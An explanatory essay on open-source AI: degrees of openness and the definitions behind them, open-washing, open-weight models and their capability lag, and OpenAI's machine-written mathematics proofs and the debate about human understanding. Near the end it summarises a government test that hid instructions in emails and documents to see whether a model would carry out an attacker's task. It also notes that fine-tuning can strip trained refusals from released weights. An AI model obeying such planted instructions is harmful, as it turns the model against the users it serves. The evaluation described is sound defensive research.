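# Open-source AI: does openness strengthen human understanding or spread risk?

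## What makes an AI model or an AI ecosystem open?

Open-source artificial intelligence is AI that its developers publish for other people to run, study, change and share. The term comes from software, where programmers have shared their source code under permissive licences for decades. People disagree about what a developer must publish for an AI to count as open source, and about whether developers should publish the most capable models at all. Supporters argue that openness lets people keep examining AI and learning from it. Critics answer that anyone can misuse a published model and nobody can take it back. Both arguments depend on what outsiders receive, which in most releases called "open-source AI" is only a very large file of numbers.

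### One model, before and after release

Kimi K3.1 Pro, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about 2.8 trillion weights. Weights are numbers, set during training, that together determine how the model behaves. Training software shows the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the real one, and slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can read them the way a programmer reads a program.

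问舟 (2026) reported in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* that Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by putting its earlier model, K3, through large-scale reinforcement learning. In this process, the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rates the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. People who have a model's weights can do something similar on a smaller scale through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as medical notes or texts in a minority language, to change what it does.

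On 23 October 2026 Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro through a programming interface. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company promised to publish the weights by 4 November. At launch the model was closed, meaning that its weights stayed with the developer. A customer's software sent text to Moonshot's computers and received text in return, so Moonshot could inspect the traffic, block a request, close an account or swap in a corrected version overnight.

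These measures are safeguards, meaning anything intended to stop misuse. Some are part of the weights, mainly the habit of refusing certain requests, which developers train into the model. Filters, monitoring and account bans are separate from the model and work only on the developer's own service. Anyone who downloaded K3.1 Pro in November got the trained habits without these separate safeguards, and further training can remove the habits too. Moonshot also cannot recall the file. Hugging Face, the site where most developers post their models, can delete its own copy, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a determined person can still get one from anyone who stored or reposted it.

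But anyone who downloads a model this large still needs the hardware to run it. The file takes up about 5.6 terabytes at two bytes per weight, and 1.4 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte per weight, which is too much for a home computer with a consumer graphics card. Most people who use a model this size will use it on somebody else's machines, but unlike users of a closed model, they can choose whose.

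### Degrees of openness

There are several levels of openness between a chatbot on a website and a model released in full. The table below combines the scale in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* with the categories in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026).

| Degree | What the developer publishes | Licence or terms | What an outsider can do | Examples |
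|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, app only | Nothing but the product | Terms of service | Type requests and read or view the results | Midjourney v7 |
| Closed, programming interface | Instructions for using the interface | Terms of service | Build software on top of the model; sometimes fine-tune it on the developer's machines | Claude 4, GPT-5 |
| Open-weight | Weights, code for running them, usually a technical report | Anything from permissive to restrictive | Run the model privately, probe its internals, fine-tune it | DeepSeek-R1, Llama 2 |
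| Open-source AI | Weights, all training and running code, a detailed description of the data | Must allow any use | All of the above, and build a roughly equivalent model | Pythia, Amber, T5 |
| Fully open | All of that plus the training data | Must allow any use | Repeat the training and trace behaviour back to the data | OLMo, Boltz-1 |

Training code shows an outsider how a model was trained, including the settings and the order of the steps. With the training data, a researcher can check whether the model solved a test problem or had already seen the answer. Documentation usually means a technical report, a "model card" listing intended uses and test results, and a "data card" describing the training data. The licence determines which uses are lawful, but *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which about 65% of the models on Hugging Face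 and 72% of the datasets had no licence. Some licences forbid using a model's output to train other models, or require users to renegotiate once a certain threshold is passed.

Even this table is coarse. In *Untangling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma divide an AI system into eight components, including the computing hardware, the hidden instructions a company adds to the start of every conversation, the operating records and the people who do the work. A developer can open each component to a different extent. They worry that lawmakers who treat openness as all or nothing tend to see only two policies, permission and prohibition. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, uses a simpler approach and plots how available a model is separately from how transparent its developer has been about it.

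### What earns the name "open source"

The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, published a definition for AI in October 2024. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it, and share it with or without changes. To make these freedoms usable, the developer must also supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. A developer who wants to call the weights alone "open source" must meet the same conditions.

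The definition does not oblige developers to hand over all the training data, and that is the part people fight about. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* contain two arguments for the omission. One is about how people work: whoever modifies a trained model starts from the weights and the code and does not necessarily go back to the original data. The other is legal. A hospital may train a model on patient records that it may not pass on, copyright law often permits training on a text but not resharing it, and a rule demanding everything would confine open-source AI to models trained on open data alone, which the Initiative expects to be a tiny niche. Developers must still share the data they lawfully can, say where to find or buy the rest, and describe closely whatever they cannot release. (On the first of these the published answers are stricter than the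 definition's own text, which calls only for a list of the public data and where to get it.)

Critics reply that the weights are a statistical digest of the data, so the data serves the role that source code does in ordinary software. Without it, they say, nobody can fully reproduce a model or check it for security. The argument about working habits seems right for modification but is much weaker for study, and the Initiative itself grants that training data is important for studying a model. Hidden data is a greater loss to someone who wants to know why a model gives a certain answer than to someone who wants to change that answer. A leading model also costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so almost nobody can afford to build an equivalent one, even when free to do so.

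When volunteers tested existing models against the draft definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed with different licences. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Most of the models that passed come from research groups and non-profits, while all those that failed come from companies.

The Model Openness Framework, whose lead author works at the Linux Foundation, grades releases instead of passing or failing them. White and colleagues separate two things that "open" usually blurs: completeness, meaning how many of 17 components a developer has released, and openness, meaning whether each component carries a licence free of restrictions. They then define three classes:

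- **Class III, Open Model:** architecture, final weights, a technical report, test results, and the model and data cards.
- **Class II, Open Tooling:** all of that plus the code for training, running and testing the model, and the test data.
- **Class I, Open Science:** all of that plus a full research paper, the training datasets, the code that prepared them, and snapshots of the weights from intermediate stages of training.

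A restrictive licence on any required component disqualifies the release from that class. White and colleagues therefore count GPT-J, which has a standard open-source licence, as open, but BLOOM, whose licence bans certain uses, as only "source-available". The framework's lowest class, Class III, is more lenient than the Initiative's definition because it requires neither training code nor training data. DeepSeek-R1, which was released without its training data, received a Class III rating in January 2025, but Smith and colleagues do not count it as open-source AI.

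Governments now want a common vocabulary too. According to *Open source in the AI age* (2026), the G7 digital ministers approved a document on "shared language" for AI openness on 29 May 2026, and the Initiative contributed to it.

### Open-washing

Critics call it open-washing when a company promotes a model as open while withholding what the word implies. The standard example is Llama 2, which Meta described as open source in 2023. Stefano Maffulli, then head of the Open Source Initiative, objected that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions". *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes his comment and argues that open-washing gives a company the good reputation and wide adoption that open source brings, without the obligations.

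The European Open Source AI Index, a database that compares what developers claim with what they release, traces the practice to Google's marketing of its BERT model in 2018. Some cases are much cruder than releasing a model under a restrictive licence. Dingemanse (2025), one of the researchers behind the Index, examined Lumo, an assistant from the Swiss email provider Proton. Proton advertised Lumo's code as fully open source and said this allowed anyone to verify its privacy. It also said Lumo ran on "open-source language models", but didn't name them.

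*Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the Reddit forum r/LocalLLaMA, where enthusiasts discuss models they run themselves, found that members knew about and argued over missing data, missing code and licence terms, but used the models anyway because they were useful. This suggests that a partly open release still has value. The study is weaker evidence on whether the label "open" misleads people, because hobbyists who run models at home are among the least likely to be misled. A purchasing department or a legislator drafting an exemption for open-source AI is more vulnerable. *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, a 2024 article in *Nature*, takes the criticism further, arguing that loose talk of openness distracts from how few companies have the means to build large AI systems.

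### Open models and open ecosystems

An open ecosystem consists of the people, models, data, code, tools and shared rules through which members of a community build on and check one another's work. A company can publish a model under any licence without belonging to one. Moonshot, for example, trained K3.1 Pro itself, chose the data and decided alone when to release it. Outsiders can do a great deal with the model, but they had no say in making it.

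A grassroots collaboration called BigScience developed BLOOM in the open, but the model's licence restricts use, so under the framework's rules it is not an open model at all. For White and colleagues, an "open community" requires more than collaboration. It must be a lasting group with neutral governance, in which no single company has control and members work on equal terms.

Much of the activity around open models concerns things other than weights. Smith and colleagues cite earlier research on 14 open language-model projects, which found people collaborating on datasets, tests, software frameworks, leaderboards and access to computing power. Intermediaries also fine-tune or compress published models and publish the results. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) puts the number of models on Hugging Face at over two million. About 200 of them account for nearly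 half of all downloads, so a great many developers build on choices made by a few. If those few keep their data and training code private, the developers who use their models cannot inspect those choices.

### From GPT-2 to DeepSeek

The dispute over publishing weights began with GPT-2, a model that now looks tiny. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but at first published only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. The company released larger versions in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Widening access in steps, with a test or waiting period before each one, is called staged release. For almost six years afterward, OpenAI offered its later GPT models only through an interface.

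In February 2023, Meta tried a different compromise, offering the weights of LLaMA, a family of models with up to 65 billion weights, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the files publicly online. On 18 July, Meta published the successor, Llama 2, with a licence that allowed most commercial use. OpenUK's *AI Openness* (2026) treats that date as the start of the current period, but says Llama 2 was "never open source".

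Llama 2 performed much worse than the closed models of its day. SemiAnalysis gives it 39.9 points on a composite of four tests, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model, V3, that scored within 1.5 points of OpenAI's GPT-4o on the same kind of scale. In January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering and performed comparably to OpenAI's o1 on several tests. That month OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source (quoted in Nobel and colleagues). In August OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss.

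Meta has moved away from open releases. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Meta's April 2026 model, Muse Spark, as available only through an interface.

### Open weights in December 2026

Most of the strongest open-weight models now come from China. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro is the strongest. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's measure of cyber ability in October. DeepSeek returned to the leading group in April with V4 Pro and V4 Flash. Alibaba counts among these developers mainly because it published the weights of Qwen3 models in 2025, but Epoch AI records Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus as available only through an interface.

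Outside China, Amazon published a model called Ergo on 1 December 2026, and the chip maker Nvidia publishes a family called Nemotron. The French company Mistral had released its Mistral 3 family a year earlier, including a model with 675 billion weights. The European Open Source AI Index welcomed it as a high-performing European option but judged it "lightweight on openness".

The usual measure of how far open-weight models are behind closed ones is the capability lag, the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated it with an index that scores models from different years on one scale. He took an open-weight model's score, found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached it, and counted the days since.

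| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out | Lag on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 days | – |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days | – |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days | 177 days |

On that day, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, while K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Ergo scored 323. The last column shows why a single figure for the lag becomes outdated. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes better weights, then drops. Averages are steadier, and Epoch AI's changed little, from around three months in October 2025 to four months for January to May 2026.

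So three to four months is a reasonable figure for general public tests, though there is reason to think it understates the open models' lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months where the questions were public but eight to ten where they were private, probably because public questions end up in training data or developers tune their models to them. The lag also varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber ability and about seven for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

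How K3.1 Pro compares with closed models depends on the benchmark. Willison reports that at its launch in October, Artificial Analysis scored it above every closed model but one, with 55 points to Claude Opus 5.5's 58. On Agent Arena, which ranks models by how real users' tasks turn out, it came first among open-weight models but 13th overall, across more than 17,500 sessions.

Size also matters to anyone who wants to run a model on their own computer. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best closed models from a year or less earlier. All these comparisons are with closed models available to the public, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released.

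## Why might open ecosystems keep AI a tool for human understanding?

Some arguments for open AI concern price, privacy or competition. Another concerns what people learn from it. Someone can have a correct answer without human understanding, which means a grasp of why something is true or how it works. Several mathematicians argued in autumn 2026 that companies with closed models supply answers, and that researchers need AI of their own if they want to understand them. Put together, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

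1. Knowledge serves people when they can examine it, explain it to one another and reuse it.
2. The market rewards companies with closed models for results and speed, and much less for explanation.
3. A community that can inspect and steer its own AI tools can make explanation the goal.
4. So AI is more likely to remain a tool for human understanding if an open ecosystem develops it than if closed companies do.

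The conclusion goes further than the premises, since a community that can aim for explanation might still aim for something else.

In *AI and Mathematical Research*, Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026) defend something close to the first premise. They argue that much of the value of mathematics lies in how people engage with it, including by explaining, thinking together and passing on insights. But they also count correct results and reliable procedures among its aims, and an engineer who only needs to know whether a formula holds can use a proof that nobody understands. The premise is more plausible if it means that an unexplained answer is worth less than an explained one, not that it is worthless.

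Mathematics is a good test of the argument because software can confirm that a proof is correct even if no person understands it. The field was also open long before AI. As Scientific American points out, anyone can read almost every modern mathematics paper for free.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers and forecasters use them for aircraft and weather. For a fluid of constant density they are

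∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f  and  ∇·u = 0

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure divided by the density, ν is the viscosity (internal friction) and f is any outside force per unit of mass. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of a small parcel of fluid, and the right side adds up the forces on it. The second equation means that the parcel never shrinks or swells.

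Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth or can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. Jean Leray proved in 1934 that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but not that they stay smooth. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

The answer, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), is that a singularity can form. The proof starts with a fluid at rest and applies a smooth force to it. A vortex spirals inward and stretches out like spaghetti, and its core speeds up as it shrinks. The terms for acceleration, pressure and viscosity become enormous, but they cancel so precisely that the outside force stays smooth and the energy stays finite. (With no force, a fluid at rest stays at rest, so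 this proof does not cover unforced flows. The official problem allows a force.)

OpenAI started on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. It gave groups of agents different versions of each problem, so some tried to prove that flows stay smooth and others the opposite. Nearly 100 agents first found a singularity in the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Staff also used Codex, the company's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

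A group of some 10,000 agents had a proof about 88 hours after the start. Across all the problems, the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens, or fragments of text. Willison calculates that this much text would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model OpenAI was already selling.

GPT-6 Astra spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step of a formal mathematical proof. A human or AI writes each definition and inference in a strict formal language, and a small program accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This works even if nobody understands the argument, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem they care about.

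OpenAI published the Lean proof and an ordinary write-up, but according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the public had no access to the model.

Mathematicians who read the write-up got little from it. James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it was "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper was "not written for humans", though he thought it could help the field after serious rewriting. Landymore (2026) reported both comments in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense of How OpenAI's Agents Solved…* about two weeks after the announcement. Two weeks is early, because mathematicians can take months or years to digest a major proof by a person, though they can usually ask that person what a step is for.

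### A checked proof and an understood one

In *After Math* (2026), the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede explain the complaint by separating two notions of proof. A logical proof is a chain of valid steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof gives mathematicians ideas about what makes a theorem true, which they can share, connect with what they already know and use on other problems. Until recently, very complicated logical proofs came with intelligible ones, because nobody could write such a logical proof without first grasping some of the key ideas. AI systems can now produce a logical proof without an intelligible one.

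De Toffoli and Duede do not blame formal proof for this, and they consider the reverse failure at least as serious. In the 1990s the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn complained about a theorem of William Thurston's on three-dimensional spaces. It contained a major insight, but his proofs were so incomplete that they risked holding up the subject. Other mathematicians could follow the ideas in Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, but they found the proof very hard to check. This was one reason Hales began a project to formalise it.

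De Toffoli and Duede conclude that OpenAI has given an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem but not really solved it. Whether they are right depends on how much "solved" requires. The Lean proof settles the question that the Clay Institute set, but the institute's explanation of why it wanted a proof supports their conclusion: "Because a proof gives not only certitude, but also understanding."

Yu Deng, a University of Chicago mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026, makes the same distinction in *陶哲轩x邓煜重磅采访* (王, 2026), a joint interview with Terence Tao of UCLA. Deng imagines one boundary around the problems that have a proof and another around those whose proofs people understand. The two coincided for centuries because the people who found proofs also read them, but AI has opened a gap. Deng is fairly hopeful about closing it. He thinks OpenAI's proofs contain some striking new ideas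 that people can digest and develop further.

### Hundreds of results at once

The gap soon widened. On 21 September, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the model that had solved Navier–Stokes had also resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems. OpenAI wanted advice on how to publish the solutions and had approached several mathematicians about an external board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead formed an independent group, which the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosts. Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (2026) lists nine members, including Timothy Gowers, Edward Witten and Martin Hairer.

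Some mathematicians doubted that the group was independent. Hairer (2026) replied in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that members are unpaid, that nobody else takes part in their conversations, and that they have accepted no limits on what they say in public except confidentiality.

The group, AGMAI for short, gathered more than 600 replies from mathematicians and published its advice on 29 September. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) opens by asking AI labs to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists cannot use. The rest of its advice is for labs that continue anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result, they should publish it in the usual way, by submitting it to a journal and giving talks about it. If nobody understands it yet, the lab must make sure that it comes to be understood and help pay for that work, but should let mathematicians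 direct it.

A week later, on 6 October, OpenAI published 722 papers. It sorted them into 372 groups and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). These results took far less effort than Navier–Stokes. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average one used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's premium service. Reading them is slower, and a mathematician who needed a week for each paper would take almost 14 years to read them all.

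In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company said that AGMAI's advice had informed the release. It followed some parts much more closely than others:

| What AGMAI asked AI labs to do | What OpenAI did or announced on 6 October |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use | Published results from such a model and defended further testing |
| Credit earlier ideas and write each proof like a normal paper | Promised better citations and exposition in future releases |
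| Put papers in a scholarly repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository while looking into community-hosted ones |
| Give the prompts, a summary of the reasoning, the time and the cost for each result | Published ten summaries of reasoning and estimates of the computing used |
| Formalise proofs as far as possible | Shared Lean versions of many proofs and promised more |
| Report how it chose the problems and how many similar ones the model failed to solve | Published statistics on the number of problems attempted |
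| Support human understanding, with independent nonprofits deciding who gets the money | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes |

OpenAI did best on checking, which it can largely automate, and worse on readable writing, which matters more for understanding. Even the checking had problems. By mid-October OpenAI had withdrawn three papers, leaving 719, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). The interviewer in 王 attributed the withdrawals to sign errors and to written arguments that did not match the accompanying Lean code. If so, a checked proof can still mislead a reader, because Lean checks only the formal version and the prose may make a different argument.

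### The case against OpenAI and the case for it

The Association for Human Mathematics, the harshest critic, replied on 7 October with its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents* (2026). The association called the publication of more than 700 files "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. It said that mathematicians had not asked for this work and that OpenAI had ignored AGMAI's central point by testing the problems on an internal model at all.

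The Association is right that OpenAI did not do what AGMAI asked first. But AGMAI also told labs with significant results to release them responsibly and as soon as possible. More than 100 of OpenAI's results already existed when AGMAI wrote this, and keeping them secret would not have helped anyone understand them. The Association's complaint about the form of the release is stronger. A lab that can publish hundreds of papers in a day creates far more work for others than it does itself, unless it also puts serious effort into explaining them.

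In its defence, OpenAI says it wants the public to know how fast AI is progressing and what to expect from the next models, and it hopes the results will lead to further mathematics. It also says that testing internal models on hard problems helps it build better tools for scientists, and that it is working to release the model behind the October results.

OpenAI has also put some money into explanation. On 15 October the Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of science, announced a $15 million programme to help mathematicians deal with the arrival of AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are partners, and OpenAI pledged $5 million.

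OpenAI then changed how it publishes. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, which announced three more discoveries on 26 October, described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who would organise groups to understand each result, and followed their advice on how to release it. With these changes, OpenAI conceded much of what De Toffoli and Duede had argued six weeks earlier.

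The change also weakens the second premise a little. OpenAI still has commercial reasons to show off results, and AGMAI had asked labs not to use mathematics as marketing. But OpenAI depends on the goodwill of scientists, who are both customers and possible recruits, and within seven weeks their complaints had led it to explain its results somewhat more. This suggests that the market for AI does not reward speed alone. Still, OpenAI had the answers first and looked for people to explain them afterwards. A community that cared mainly about understanding would probably have involved those people from the start. Tao says in the interview that he would have preferred this, and that mathematicians would have digested the results faster.

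### A "CERN" for AI-assisted science

Other mathematicians wanted an alternative to the companies' models. In *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, Koukoulopoulos (2026) gives four reasons not to leave the most capable AI to a handful of firms.

He first raises confidentiality. Some research uses sensitive or even classified data, so scientists need strong protection and somebody to hold responsible for a breach.

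Unpublished ideas also need protection. Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had solved a version of the Euler problem before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before the pair made it public. The company considers it unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from their use of its products helped improve its models. According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), the episode raised the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. It may also make researchers less willing to share problems. For Koukoulopoulos, even the possibility of reuse is enough to damage trust.

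Third, Koukoulopoulos argues that competition pushes companies towards quick, spectacular demonstrations, while science also needs verification, attribution, careful exposition and human understanding. He cites Julia Stadlmann, who worked for two years on the first improvement in more than a decade to a record about gaps between prime numbers. AI-assisted efforts beat her result within days. He worries about a system in which organisations with far greater resources can overtake years of a young researcher's work almost immediately, though he does not want anyone to withhold stronger results.

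His fourth reason is unequal access. OpenAI used unreleased models for Navier–Stokes and several other advances, so researchers the company employs or invites have abilities that nobody else can buy. AGMAI shares this concern. Alonso (2026), in *Reseña de «Responsible release of AI-generated mathematics»*, reads its advice as a call for fair access to keep science from dividing into ranks. The mathematician Capucci (2026) concludes from the same advice that labs would help mathematics more by giving all mathematicians equal access to their best models than by solving problems themselves.

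OpenAI has mainly addressed access through a programme of free accounts for researchers. *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), which OpenAI published when the programme launched in July, argued that the benefits of the most advanced AI should not stay with a few companies and rich laboratories. In November OpenAI expanded the programme to as many as 200,000 researchers, and according to its *Broadening access to AI for scientists*, it does not train on their data by default. Each grant covers ChatGPT Plus, a subscription that anyone can buy. The grants help researchers who cannot afford the subscription, but Koukoulopoulos was complaining about models that no subscription includes.

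His proposed remedy is named after CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments fund together. Governments would pay for frontier AI systems, which any researcher could use for free up to a certain level. Projects that needed large teams of agents or a lot of computing would apply for more. He notes that Canada has committed C$2 billion over five years to its own AI computing, and that the EU is offering up to €10 billion in public money towards as many as seven very large AI computing centres.

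Budgets of this size could pay for some large research projects. At list prices, OpenAI's September effort would have cost $15 million, which is a lot for a mathematics department but not for a government. Training a competitive model would cost far more, and the public laboratory would have to keep training new ones to stay near the frontier. Koukoulopoulos's plan also doesn't depend on open weights. A public laboratory could meet most of his objections with a closed model if scientists trusted the laboratory with their data.

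### Models that mathematicians govern

The SAIR Foundation, a nonprofit for science and AI whose board Tao chairs, wants mathematicians to build models themselves. Its plan, described in *Building Open Models for the Mathematical Community*, is closer to open-source AI than to an ordinary open-weight release. SAIR promises openly licensed weights and code, published training methods, and tests that others can repeat. It would document where the training data came from, say which parts it could not share, and train on users' data only with their explicit consent.

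Mathematicians would also govern the project, setting its priorities and deciding how to use shared resources. Public rules would let members propose changes and hold leaders to account. Companies could contribute computing power, but SAIR wants the community's research to stay independent of them.

The first models would help with the everyday work of understanding difficult arguments, checking references, exploring examples, writing code and formalising proofs. This is closer to the third premise than anything else in the dispute, because SAIR includes understanding among the models' first tasks. But SAIR plans to judge the models by how reliably they help, whether people can verify the results, and what they cost to run. None of these directly measures whether a mathematician understands more after using a model, so a model could do well on all three and still leave its users with proofs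 they cannot explain.

Tao has also demonstrated Open Math OS, a platform from a nonprofit he founded. It offers mathematicians open-source models, cloud computing and collaboration tools, according to UCLA's *Mathematicians develop their own AI tools amid concerns over commercial models* (2026). In October, Caltech (2026) announced a platform it built with the American Institute of Mathematics to organise and synthesise mathematical work while also considering its human side.

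Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher and early promoter of open-source software, argued in a keynote on 2 December that open source worked because of its "architecture of participation" and was never really about licences (Tamari, 2026). By this he meant that systems had separate parts and agreed ways of connecting them, so anyone could add or replace a part without breaking the whole. His example is Unix, an operating system with a small core surrounded by many independent tools. He thinks science has a similar structure, since no one does all of it. Tamari's summary, *Tim O'Reilly keynote*, was written from notes with help from Anthropic's Claude, so the wording may not be O'Reilly's.

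The ecosystem around a language model fits this description better than the model itself. A programmer can swap one Unix tool for a better one, but nobody can replace the part of a weights file that handles geometry with somebody else's. O'Reilly grants that people don't yet know what the "unit of sharing" is for AI. In the ecosystem, one group of mathematicians can write tests for the model, another can maintain a library of Lean proofs, and a third can rewrite the model's arguments, without any of them retraining the model or asking the others' permission.

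### Would openness have made the proofs clearer?

Mathematicians learned little from the Navier–Stokes proof even though it was public and machine-checked, so open publication and formal checking do not guarantee understanding, even together. It is less clear what would have helped, because the mathematicians' proposals combine open weights, community governance, public money and better writing, which each do something different.

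Open weights would have let mathematicians question the model that wrote the proof. They could have asked it to restate a step, work through a simpler case, or try the argument without an outside force. Doing this on university computers, where no company would see their questions, would have largely met Koukoulopoulos's first two objections. Many departments could probably have afforded this for a result from October, which took three hours of computing, but few could have repeated the search with 10,000 agents. However, a company can also let people question its model through an interface, so for explanation alone, access to the model matters more than having its weights.

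Open weights would not have made the original proof easier to read either, because how a model writes depends on what its training rewarded. Lean scores correctness very well, since it can accept or reject a formal proof automatically. No program can measure as reliably whether a proof has taught a reader anything. A community that rewarded its model only for proofs Lean accepts could publish every weight and still end up with proofs as opaque as OpenAI's.

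**Open governance** could change what the model learns to do, and this is where the third premise is strongest. Thousands of mathematicians who want to learn from a model are well placed to judge its explanations. They could rate them, write examples of clear proofs and refuse to count a result as finished until somebody could teach it. A company can hire mathematicians to do the same work, but a self-governing community could keep explanation as a goal even when a rival was about to solve a famous problem.

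Mathematicians who run their own AI project might not want to put human understanding first. Tao argues in the interview that mathematicians helped create this problem by giving the most prestige to whoever solved a problem first. This used to work reasonably well, since a person who solved a hard problem usually understood it, could explain it and trained students in the methods. OpenAI could win the same prestige with the answer alone, and mathematicians running their own AI project would be tempted to do the same.

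Some mathematicians want to change those incentives. Thirty-two of them met at Harvard in October, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that the field stop placing most value on the first proof of a result, especially when AI can produce one with little effort. It also recommends that hiring and promotion committees give credit for exposition, including turning a verified AI proof into readable mathematics. If universities did this, the third premise would become much more convincing, whether the AI was open or closed.

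**Public funding** pays for computing and people's time. It could support an open community model, but it could also buy access to a closed one or pay mathematicians to study what companies publish. The Simons programme already helps mathematicians evaluate AI-produced research, with money from two of the companies that keep their models closed. A funder that does not sell AI has less reason to hurry. But governments like spectacular results too, and a public laboratory that has to justify an expensive model might favour famous problems over patient explanation.

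Good exposition produces understanding most directly, and a closed model can provide it. AGMAI expects labs to improve their first drafts substantially before publication, because language models already make this easy. OpenAI's announcement gave lay readers a reasonable picture of the shrinking vortex. Experts needed much more, such as an explanation of why the large terms cancel and which steps might work for other equations.

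Volunteers have begun to write such guides themselves. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *oai-math-revised*, invited students, professors and enthusiasts to improve OpenAI's papers, which they said could be hard to understand and have incomplete citations. They set up a public repository for the revised versions and asked for reviewers in each branch of mathematics. This open community can work without the closed model's weights because OpenAI published the proofs, but the volunteers still have to find time to work out what hundreds of them mean.

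## What has open access to models allowed researchers to find out?

Researchers studying a closed model can send it text and read its replies, but they cannot see how it produces them. With open models, they have examined the internal workings, repeated experiments that companies ran on closed models, and measured what a model learned from particular training texts. Some of this work needs only the weights, but the rest also needs the training data, which most developers of open-weight models keep private.

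### What each kind of study needs

Plenty of research doesn't require access to a model's weights. Researchers can measure how often an attack works by trying it and counting the successes. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, did this with Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2. It hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks, to see whether the model would carry out an attacker's task. Z.ai had published no results of this kind. CAISI ran the same tests on closed American models without needing their weights.

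Open weights help even for these tests, because the downloaded file never changes. A company can alter a closed model without documenting it, and *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) points out that nobody can then repeat an earlier study.

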